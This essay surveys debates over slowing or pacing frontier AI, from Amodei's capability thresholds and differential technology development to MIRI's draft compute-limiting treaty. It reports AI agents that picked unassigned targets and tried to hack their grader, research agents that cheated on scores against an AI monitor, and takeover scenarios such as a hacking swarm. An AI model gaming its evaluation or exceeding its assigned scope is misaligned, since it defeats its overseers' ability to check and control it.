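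By September 2026 Amodei had two reasons to want slower progress. The first was that AI was helping to build its successors at several companies, including Anthropic. The second was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had chosen targets nobody had given them and had tried to hack into the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His case later gained support from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports.

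He also thinks researchers could now make good use of extra time, because they can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. An extra year or two spent on alignment, he writes, could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

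Pacing AI development would delay cures, as a pause would, so the benefits of AI distinguish the two less clearly than Amodei suggests. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and in Big Technology's profile *the making of dario amodei* Amodei is angry at people who say he wants to slow things down. Unlike a pause, pacing lets a company move on once its safeguards have caught up. If they never caught up, the thresholds would block the next model indefinitely, which in practice would be a pause.

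The argument about authoritarian states also applies to both. Amodei says in WPXI's report that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A slowdown of one or two years would therefore use up the whole lead, unless the lead grew or China also slowed down. Amodei wants the United States to extend its lead by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres elsewhere, according to InfoCom. He also wants it to negotiate a limit with China on recursive self-improvement, which he compares with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and considers only just possible, according to Infobae.

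Infobae objected in September that Anthropic had only agreed to let others monitor it, while any real slowdown depended on other people. That was fair at the time. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, but gaining an extra year or two would still require rivals and governments to cooperate.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If Amodei would, he and the campaigners for a pause disagree mainly about whether anyone could arrange one. Mowshowitz presumes he would not, in which case the worry about China is irrelevant, and Amodei has to show that the benefits of AI, together with his confidence that people can build it safely, outweigh the risk of continuing to develop it.

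### Whether Anthropic's presence lowers the risk

Amodei concedes that a company at the front speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz describes this as running two races at once, because Anthropic encourages its rivals both to adopt better practices and to sooner build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He adds that Anthropic has less reason to be first if, as Amodei says, the race to the top also works from second place.

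The usual reply is that others would build the technology anyway, and less carefully. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic moves quickly, and a 60% chance when any other company does, then Anthropic stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

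The calculation needs two more quantities. Let *q* be the chance that Anthropic, if it stays in the race, builds the system that decides the outcome. Let *s* be the number of percentage points by which its presence lowers everyone's chances by making the race faster. If Anthropic stays, the chance of a good outcome, in per cent, is

80*q* + 60(1 − *q*) − *s* = 60 + 20*q* − *s*

If Anthropic leaves, the chance is 60%. With *q* at one in four, staying adds five points before subtracting *s*, the loss from speed, so it helps only if *s* is below five. The race to the top could make the other companies safer, which would raise the 60 in the first expression. The case for Anthropic therefore depends heavily on *s*, which is very hard to estimate.

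Mowshowitz's deeper objection is that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate" for what the company is trying to build. He grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, and that careless builders can make the risks much worse.

If he is right, every step in the chain could work and the industry would still settle on practices that fail. Mowshowitz says the essay doesn't explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build such systems safely, or how Amodei would discover in time that it couldn't.

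Amodei can answer that the top is a standard companies can keep raising, and that his thresholds would force safety to rise along with capability. That only works if someone can measure how safe a model is, and Infobae quotes Amodei as saying that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside their models.

Amodei is judging his own company when he says that Anthropic's track record validates its strategy. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, and believes he is sincere. But Karpf thinks all the September proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way. He wants government to steer AI development.

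Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators' pay. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the money will eventually apply for a job there. If they earn as much as the staff, he expects the money to come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in scandal. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are in the banks only because the government requires it.

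The November proposals partly meet this objection, since they would make evaluators compulsory, and Amodei now says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A law could give evaluators authority that Anthropic cannot withdraw, but it would not by itself settle who pays them or stop them from hoping for a job at the company they inspect. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace is weak evidence of independence, because it supports Amodei's own case for slowing down. A report that Anthropic had broken one of its safety promises, published against the company's wishes, would be much stronger evidence.

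## The view that the order of inventions can be changed

Under the capability thresholds Amodei wants, an agency would hold back a model until its safeguards were adequate. The idea that protection should come before danger is older than today's AI. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent a technology that is feasible and very profitable, but that they can change how fast different technologies develop and perhaps which one comes first. He called for differential technological development: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other technologies.

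Bostrom's main example was nanotechnology. He feared tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, and he thought a ban would offer little safety because a single breach could be fatal to humanity. He therefore wanted defences ready before many states or groups could build such robots. In biology, he wanted vaccines, drugs and sensors developed faster and biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

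This view is compatible with much of what Mechanize's founders say. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which says that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually gain every important capability technology can provide. Sandberg points out that the order can still vary, because many technologies develop slowly and independently of one another. He sees no strong reason why long sea voyages had to come before vaccines, and the opposite order could have prevented massive epidemics in the Americas. Reversing the order is harder than it sounds, because modern vaccines needed a lot of other science. But people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549, which suggests that at least one useful protection could have come early.

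### A defence two years early or two years late

Imagine that in 2030 a machine goes on sale that lets a small group make a dangerous virus. Engineers are also building a network of sensors that spots new viruses in time to contain them, and they could finish it in either 2028 or 2032.

| Start of year | Sensors two years early | Sensors two years late |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | The sensors start working | Nothing changes |
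| 2030 | The machine goes on sale, with sensors in place | The machine goes on sale, with no sensors |
| 2032 | Nothing changes | The sensors start working |
| 2040 | People have both | People have both |

Suppose the chance of a disaster is 5% a year with the machine but no sensors, and 1% a year with both. From 2030 to 2040, the chance of at least one disaster is:

- sensors two years early: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%
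- sensors two years late: 1 − (0.95² × 0.99⁸) = 16.7%

From 2032 both worlds have the same technology, and the extra seven points of risk come entirely from the two unprotected years. Either delaying the machine until 2032 or finishing the sensors sooner would have removed those years. Bringing both forward by two years would still have left two unprotected years.

Some defences need a much longer lead. Sandberg's example is encryption that withstands quantum computers, which could eventually break nearly all current systems. A spy can record a coded message today and decode it once such a computer exists. If the message must stay secret for 20 years, its sender needs the new encryption 20 years before the threat arrives. NIST, the US standards agency, published its first standards for this kind of encryption in August 2024.

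### Kinds of protective technology

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) turned Bostrom's short passage into an approach for governments, companies and research funders. Its co-authors include Sandberg and Allan Dafoe, the theorist of military-economic adaptationism. The paper separates technologies that increase a particular risk from those that reduce it, and divides the risk-reducing ones into safety, defensive and substitute technologies. Sandberg's chapter gives examples of each, and AI may have counterparts.

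| Kind | How it lowers the risk | Sandberg's example | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Changes the risky technology itself | Locks that prevent misuse of nuclear weapons | Training that makes a model refuse to help build weapons |
| Defensive | Protects people but leaves the risky technology as it is | Seat belts and airbags | Software that repairs flaws before an AI attacker can use them |
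| Substitute | Does the same job with less risk | Clean energy in place of fossil fuels | A system that answers questions but can't act on its own |

The nuclear locks also show that a protective technology may not protect anyone even after it has been invented. Sandberg writes that the US military resented the locks, took many years to adopt them properly, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros.

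The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the approach but keeps the same three kinds. An earlier draft, *Differential technology development* (2022), also says the approach can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely. Solar power is a good example, since coal was already in wide use.

Sandberg is most interested in speeding up protective technologies, partly because that requires less agreement than slowing down dangerous ones. Suppose ten laboratories could each release something dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 65% (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Suppose instead that ten funders consider a protective project, and each has a 60% chance of wrongly rejecting it. The chance that all ten reject it is 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). The calculation assumes that the funders judge independently and that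 any one of them could pay for the whole project. Those assumptions are plausible for a new kind of air filter, but much less so for a worldwide network of sensors.

### Defensive accelerationism

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has made a similar idea popular among technologists. In late 2023 he published an essay, *My techno-optimism*, in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023). Buterin is enthusiastic about technology in general but fears that superintelligent AI could cause ruin or permanently take power away from people. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) described his programme as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

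The words "decentralized and democratic" add a political test that Bostrom's definition lacks. A castle protects the people inside it but makes them dependent on its lord. Buterin wants defence to resemble democratic Switzerland, or Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where many people long lived outside state control. Mass surveillance would probably fail Buterin's test, although Bostrom listed surveillance in 2002 as a technology worth pursuing because it could help enforce regulations.

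Buterin chooses projects by asking how an AI might take over. The news site Bitcoinist quotes him as saying that it could hack our computers, create a plague or make us distrust one another. He favours secure hardware and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what it should, to prevent hacking. He favours open-source vaccines and cleaner indoor air to protect against a plague, and cleaner air helps against any airborne virus, natural or designed. To counter distrust, he favours prediction markets and Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts. He is warier of weapons. Ukraine cheaply destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet with hardly any navy of its own, but he warns that weapons built for one war may be used in a very different one.

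By 2025 Buterin thought that developing defences faster might not be enough if superintelligence came within a few years. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc"* (2025), he proposed legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" on hardware that could cut available computing power by 90–99%. The pause would require a very different kind of politics from his other projects because it needs control over chips almost everywhere, while anyone with money can start making air filters.

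### Whether policy can change what inventors work on

All these plans assume that money and rules can redirect invention. The best evidence comes from environmental economics. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hémous, 2012) models an economy that can run on a dirty input, such as coal power, or a clean one, such as solar power. Scientists improve whichever input will earn them more. Coal starts with the larger market and the better technology, so improving it pays more, and each improvement widens its lead. If the government does nothing, scientists in the model keep improving coal, eventually causing an environmental disaster.

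A carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can break this cycle. Once solar power is far enough ahead, scientists keep working on it out of the same self-interest, so a temporary policy can have a lasting effect. Waiting makes the switch more expensive, because coal's lead grows in the meantime. A temporary policy is enough only if solar power is a close substitute for coal. If it is a poor substitute, demand for coal keeps growing with the economy, and the government has to intervene permanently.

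*Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre, Hémous and colleagues, 2016) tested part of this theory on the car industry. The economists collected patents from 80 countries and sorted them into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars, and dirty ones, for combustion engines. Companies that sell in different countries face different fuel prices, so the economists estimated a separate price for each of more than 3,000 patent holders. When the fuel price, including tax, was 10% higher, companies filed about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. They also tended to stay with the kind of technology they already knew, as the model predicts. Patents don't measure which cars are sold, but the fall in dirty patents suggests that companies shifted their efforts rather than inventing more of everything.

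Support for solar power went well beyond patents. Sandberg reports that the price of a panel falls by about 20% every time the total volume shipped doubles. After ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold growth, a panel costs about 11% of its original price (0.8¹⁰). Somebody had to buy the early panels while coal was much cheaper, and governments often paid for this through subsidies and guaranteed prices. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) credited policies that enlarged the market with about 60% of the roughly 97% fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Their estimate would be too high if many of the buyers would have bought panels without the policies.

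In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators, aerosols and foams that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry did not yet have replacements ready for every use. DuPont, the largest producer, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed as a treaty came closer. The economist Eugénie Dugoua later found that patents and articles on CFC substitutes increased greatly after the agreement, compared with those on similar molecules.

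Countries have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty controls. Some of the replacements, called HFCs, don't damage the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too. Bostrom named ozone-destroying chemicals as a case where rules may be good enough even if some people break them. Such rules may not be enough for AI, because one dangerous system might do far more damage than a few illegal refrigerators.

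### Pointing AI labour at safety

In the economists' model, policy works by moving a limited number of scientists from one field to another. AI systems that can do research might make that limit matter much less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether such systems can do useful safety work. They covered ten ways models misbehave, including deception, leaking private information and sycophancy, which here means giving in to a user's false belief.

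For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the result and the agent tried again, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and the rules barred them from copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

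Anthropic reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. In all ten cases, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never trained against. The methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. They acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours and couldn't test and revise the idea, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Five agents at about $4 an hour each cost $960 for 48 hours, not counting the chips that train the models, while one researcher at $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

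In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. After about 60 hours, Sonnet had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But Sonnet was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, and the audit covered only the ten failures. The released model had much broader training.

The experiment is good evidence that people can direct AI labour at safety when they already know what is wrong and can measure it. It is weaker evidence that AI labour will speed up safety research more than capability research, because a company could use similar agents to make its models better at programming. Chen and colleagues worry that feedback is easier to get for capability than for safety. Some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and others have no test, so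 the agents would have no feedback to improve from.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. An AI monitor caught these cases, but it might have missed an agent that tried harder to cheat.

### When protection and danger are hard to separate

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) doubts that people can reliably tell which new technologies are protective. A missile shield looks defensive, but it may make a country more willing to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help protect the world from nanotechnology, but Nielsen suspects that few people would now call work on superintelligence protective. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban, like a lock, can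 be worth having even if a determined person can get past it.

Nielsen considers flame-retardant building materials a clear case of a protective technology. But HBCD, a flame retardant used in building insulation, turned out to persist in the environment and build up in animals, and in 2013 governments agreed to eliminate it. Some protections also move the danger to other people. *Thinking Out Loud*, a forum post, gives the example of large SUVs, which shift risk onto people in smaller cars. Sandberg accepts that forecasts often fail but thinks some are fairly reliable, such as that solar power is roughly good and a new long-lived poison roughly bad. Nielsen proposes that independent people regularly reassess each technology.

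The same AI model can be used for both attack and defence, so the order depends on who gets it first. ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8* describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model from April 2026 to look for flaws in important software. Within a month, Anthropic and its partners claimed to have found more than 10,000 serious flaws. This head start protects people only if someone fixes the flaws before attackers get an equally capable model.

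Safety research can also bring dangerous capabilities sooner. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that safety researchers helped develop, also made chatbots useful enough to sell. Such a project still helps if it brings safeguards forward by a year and dangerous capabilities by only three months, because the unprotected period shrinks by nine months. It does harm if the two numbers are reversed. Developers may also respond to better safeguards by taking more risks, as drivers might with better brakes. *Notes on risk compensation* explains this effect using AI as an example but leaves open how large it would be.

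Finding a good substitute is the hardest part of the solar power example to repeat with AI. Electricity from a solar panel runs a fridge as well as electricity from coal. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop what he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. If Mechanize's founders are right that agents are far more useful than tools, many customers won't accept Scientist AI as a replacement for agents. Under the 2012 model, governments would then have to keep taxing or restricting the riskier systems indefinitely.

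Making the agents safer only partly avoids this problem. Customers will pay for an agent that doesn't delete their files, but they have much less reason to pay for one that refuses to help them harm a stranger, so that kind of safety is more likely to need a law or public money.

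## The view that development can be slowed or stopped

Some people doubt that defences against very capable AI will be ready before the danger arrives, so they would rather slow or stop the dangerous work itself. For years this idea was unpopular even among people who feared that AI might kill everyone. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, asked them to reconsider. Grace uses "slowing down" broadly to cover less progress in AI overall, a shift of effort from riskier kinds of AI to safer ones, or a halt to some kinds of work until people can be confident that the work is safe.

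### Grace's answers to the pessimists

Grace mainly objects to a double standard. People in AI safety had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI, and they knew how ambitious that was. When someone suggested that people stop building dangerous AI instead, they replied that nobody could coordinate so many people. If they had given up as easily on technical problems, she writes, the field would not exist, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, would have quit in 2005.

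The comparison shows that difficulty alone is a poor reason to dismiss a slowdown, but not that a slowdown is feasible, since both projects may be too hard. Grace claims only a little more. She tentatively guesses that some attempts to slow AI are worth making, and she mostly wants people to think about it.

One reason people gave her for not trying was that technology advances along a fixed path. She answers that people have held back many valuable technologies, from human cloning to geoengineering, and that they often neglect even technologies nobody opposes. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. The case suggests that economic forces can be weaker than they look. But AI is now one of the most heavily funded technologies in the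 world, so nobody can count on neglect to slow it.

Others thought it impossible to persuade enough people of the danger. Grace cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity, and says she has never had trouble discussing the risk with strangers. She guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI labs would bring "a decent slow-down", though she admits she has little evidence. For several years, events went against this guess. A leader who is fully convinced of the danger can still keep going if he expects everyone else to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, quote Sam Altman, who in 2015 called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence and went on to build AI anyway. They add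 that Elon Musk joined the race because he believed it would happen without him.

Another worry was that ignorant regulators would write bad rules. Grace replies that bad rules still slow development, because obstructing a project takes much less understanding than making it work. That is true of a general slowdown, but to hold back only dangerous models, regulators must be able to recognise them.

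Some people also feared that campaigning for a slowdown would betray friends who build AI and turn the whole profession against safety research. Grace thinks "betray" is the wrong word, since many of those researchers share the fear and none of them has a right to endanger the world. Events have partly supported her. El Patagónico's *Más de 1.100 expertos en IA reclaman poner límites a su desarrollo* reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including 550 from Anthropic and 369 from OpenAI, signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on ways to control the pace of AI. Both companies supported the letter. It is much milder than a call to stop, so it doesn't show how the signatories or their companies would react to one.

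The final objection was that a huge effort might delay AI by only a couple of years. Grace thinks that people who worry about AI tend to treat any delay short of forever as worthless. One extra year gives humanity eight billion person-years, and only a tiny part of that has to go to something useful for the delay to be worthwhile. Governments and public opinion also change in the meantime, and the public could then support a longer delay.

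Her essay seems to have changed what some people worked on. An early reader, who later reviewed it on the forum LessWrong, recalls a large shift towards slowing AI around the time it appeared, and ranks it among the most important posts of 2022. The reviewer accepts most of the arguments but dislikes how people have acted on them. The reviewer says campaigners have won support with complaints about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and damage to romantic relationships. If those were reasons to stop AI, the reviewer argues, they would also be reasons to oppose much other technology, and the reviewer thinks technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success. The reviewer still thinks alliances with such campaigners are probably a good idea, but finds it hard to join one without absorbing its beliefs.

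### Lovely on inevitability

The journalist Garrison Lovely made the case for a wider audience in a 2025 *Guardian* essay, whose opening he published in his newsletter, Obsolete. In 2019, Altman had echoed the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in saying that technology happens because it is possible. Lovely replies that technology comes from deliberate human choices, that powerful forces motivate those choices, and that people have shaped such forces before. He concludes that no technology is inevitable, even one as tempting as human-level AI.

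Mechanize's founders could accept that people make the choices and still predict what competition will lead them to choose. The blog post *On Inevitability* makes the dispute easier to settle by requiring claims of inevitability to include a number of years. Even if machines are certain to overtake people within a million years, that doesn't mean anyone should build such machines today, just as the fact that a person will die someday doesn't mean they should die now. A claim that human-level AI is inevitable within five years would matter for today's decisions, but it needs much stronger evidence.

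A Hoover Institution article places Lovely and Dario Amodei on opposite sides of a misleading choice between humans and machines. It argues that people already use AI widely, and that AI's meaning will depend on the uses they design. This argument is reasonable for today's AI, but it doesn't answer Lovely's question of whether to build the next kind.

### Four proposals

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how far to go. Their proposals differ most in what someone would have to measure and how many parties would have to take part.

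| Proposal | What stops | When work resumes | What it needs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | Nothing, but each step takes longer | It never stops | A measure of progress, and authority over a few leading companies |
| Conditional pause | Work on models that show an agreed warning sign | When developers have fixed the problem | Tests that catch the sign in time, and someone who can order a stop |
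| Ban until conditions are met | Work towards superintelligence | When the conditions hold | A definition that works before superintelligence exists, and a judge of the conditions |
| Long halt | Large training runs and research that makes AI more capable | Possibly after decades | Nearly every country, with control over chips and some research |

In their letter of July 2026, the employees asked for AI development to be paced. *We Should Slow Down*, a blog post from the following month, also calls for pacing and argues that the leading companies must justify their debts and valuations and that only government can slow them down. In September, during the UN General Assembly, three civil society groups used AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) to urge governments to limit recursive self-improvement. This would restrict one especially dangerous activity and leave most AI work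 unrestricted.

A conditional pause resembles Grace's suggestion that laboratories agree in advance what precautions to take in well-defined situations, including when to stop a line of research. Amodei's capability thresholds would work similarly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti argues against waiting for "another warning shot". His objection is serious if the first clear sign of danger could be the disaster itself.

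The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025. The 30-word statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. More than 71,000 people have signed. Signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon and the Democratic foreign policy expert Susan Rice, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban "in the usual sense".

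An introduction to the statement mentions economic obsolescence and lost freedoms as well as extinction, so people could sign for very different reasons. The LessWrong reviewer had mixed feelings about this kind of alliance. Its breadth helps show politicians that opposition to superintelligence crosses party lines. It may be less useful later, because signatories who agree on the ban might disagree about when to lift it, and the statement doesn't specify who would judge whether its conditions have been met.

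In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, wants to "close the gates" to human-level general AI as well as superintelligence, and to build something else instead. He also welcomed a milder plan, the call for pacing that world leaders made at the UN in September 2026, but said the urgency of the situation required practical solutions (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*).

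Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most extreme position. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California. Scher and colleagues, also at MIRI, have drafted a treaty that would halt development, possibly for decades.

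### How MIRI's draft agreement would work

The most capable models need enormous amounts of computation, so the draft by Scher and colleagues limits how many floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, a developer may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
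| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Above 10²³, for further training of a model that already exists | Banned |

The cap is strict, since between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. One of them, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ to train. Under the cap, people could keep using those models but could not greatly improve them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training, so they limit computation instead.

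To enforce the cap, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, every country in the agreement would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared facility. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. Each chip can do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so the time sixteen of them need to reach the lower limit is

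10²² ÷ (16 × 10¹⁵) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

Reaching the banned level of 10²⁴ would take a hundred times as long, about two years, so someone with a small hidden cluster could break the rule, but only slowly.

Inspectors would watch the declared facilities with cameras, measure their power use and rerun some of the reported work to check the reports. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs far more communication between chips than running a finished model does, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owners would have to switch those chips off.

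New chips are fairly easy to track, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced ones and one Dutch company, ASML, makes a machine needed to produce them. Old chips are harder to track. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 100,000 chips easily and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about those with 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite difficult.

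Chip controls would also weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, developers would need 1/243 of the computation after five years, and a model that takes sixteen chips two years to train today would take them three days. The draft therefore restricts research on general training methods and on faster AI chips, but not work on specific applications. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the restricted research, so governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but think a halt would fail without it.

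A council of the United States and China would govern the agreement. Other countries would join partly because members could keep using and making chips under supervision, while outsiders could not buy them. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions against a country that kept building, and could then escalate to disrupting the work in other ways. Keeping chips in known places would also make them easier to disable.

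Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for this doesn't exist, so they propose building up to it in stages. When they wrote, they assumed that AI models could not yet contribute much to building better ones, so inspectors could concentrate on training. AI now helps build new models, so inspectors would also have to check what existing models are being used for, which Scher and colleagues warn is much harder.

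### Expecting disaster and still acting

Yudkowsky and Soares are among the gravest pessimists about AI, yet their pessimism is conditional on someone building it. The chance of disaster is

chance that someone builds superintelligence × chance of disaster if they do

Suppose superintelligence, if built, has a 95% chance of being fatal. A treaty that cuts the chance of building it from 90% to 30% then lowers the overall risk from 85.5% to 28.5%. If the chance of it being fatal is only 10%, the same treaty lowers the risk from 9% to 3%. The more certain someone is that superintelligence would be fatal, the more a treaty is worth, provided that people can still make one. Persuasion's 2026 essay *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* takes this position, arguing that no technical solution is coming but that there is still time to step back.

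These pessimists doubt that anyone can succeed alone. Grace quotes Yudkowsky's 2022 argument that if the most careful laboratories stopped, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. He wrote that restraint by all the powerful actors would only postpone the problem unless progress in both hardware and software halted worldwide. He meant this as a reason to despair of simply deciding not to build AI. MIRI's draft, with its controls on chips and research, is an attempt to meet that condition.

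### What a slowdown might cost

The main technical objection is that a pause could lead to a sudden jump when it ends, because chips and algorithms would keep improving in the meantime. Researchers call this built-up potential an overhang. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for four years but let everything else continue. Algorithms that improve threefold each year would become 81 times more efficient (3⁴). If chips also delivered four times as much computing power per dollar, the first developer to train a larger model after the ban could get 324 times as much effective computing power per dollar as before. People would have had no experience with the models in between, and one developer might get far ahead of everyone else.

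This is a good argument against a short pause that covers only training. It is weaker against MIRI's draft, which restricts research on algorithms and chips and would let the council limit chip production. Governments could also lift a cap gradually. Pacing mostly avoids the problem, because developers keep training and studying new models.

Amodei argues that safety research goes better with more advanced models. If so, perhaps people should save their limited power to slow AI development until just before AI becomes dangerous. Grace thought in 2022 that waiting could turn out better or worse than acting sooner. Scher and colleagues would rather stop too early, because nobody can reliably predict when AI will become dangerous.

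A slowdown could also let less careful developers take the lead. The American lead over China is short, and Scher and colleagues estimate that even a deal between the two countries, without global enforcement, would give them only a couple of years or so before someone else caught up. Grace still doubts that racing is the right response, and she explains why with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses one unit, and a player who builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In an ordinary arms race, each does better by building, whatever the other does. Grace then adds a chance *p* that any building destroys everything, in which case both players lose ten units.

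- If the rival holds back, building brings 9 − 20*p* and holding back brings 0, so building pays only if *p* is below 45%.
- If the rival builds, building brings −1 − 10*p* and holding back brings −10, so building pays only if *p* is below 90%.

In Grace's simple model of an AI race, if the chance of AI causing doom is between 45% and 90%, each player does best by copying the other, and a credible promise to hold back could keep both safe. Most experts put the chance well below 45%, and at that level the game is still an arms race. But these thresholds depend on payoffs Grace invented, and extinction would surely be a loss more than ten times as large as the cost of building AI. In a more detailed model, she assumes that AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and that the rival spends nothing on safety. Going as slowly as possible can still be the best choice if half of one side's safety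 work also protects the other.

A slowdown would also delay the benefits of AI. Grace suspects that some people oppose one because they hope AI will arrive in time to save their own lives. She replies that narrow medical AI could do much of what they want, and MIRI's draft would allow that work. Some cures might still need more general systems. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a 20-year halt would mean 120 million more deaths, equal to 1.5% of the eight billion people alive. To save more of those people than would die because of it, the halt would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily think a halt would do that, but a risk of 1% is too small to fall that far.

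Enforcing a halt would also give governments a great deal of power. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse its ability to track researchers and inspect computers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave about one to ten people in control of it. This comparison depends on superintelligence being near, because if it is a century away, the surveillance would start now and prevent very little.

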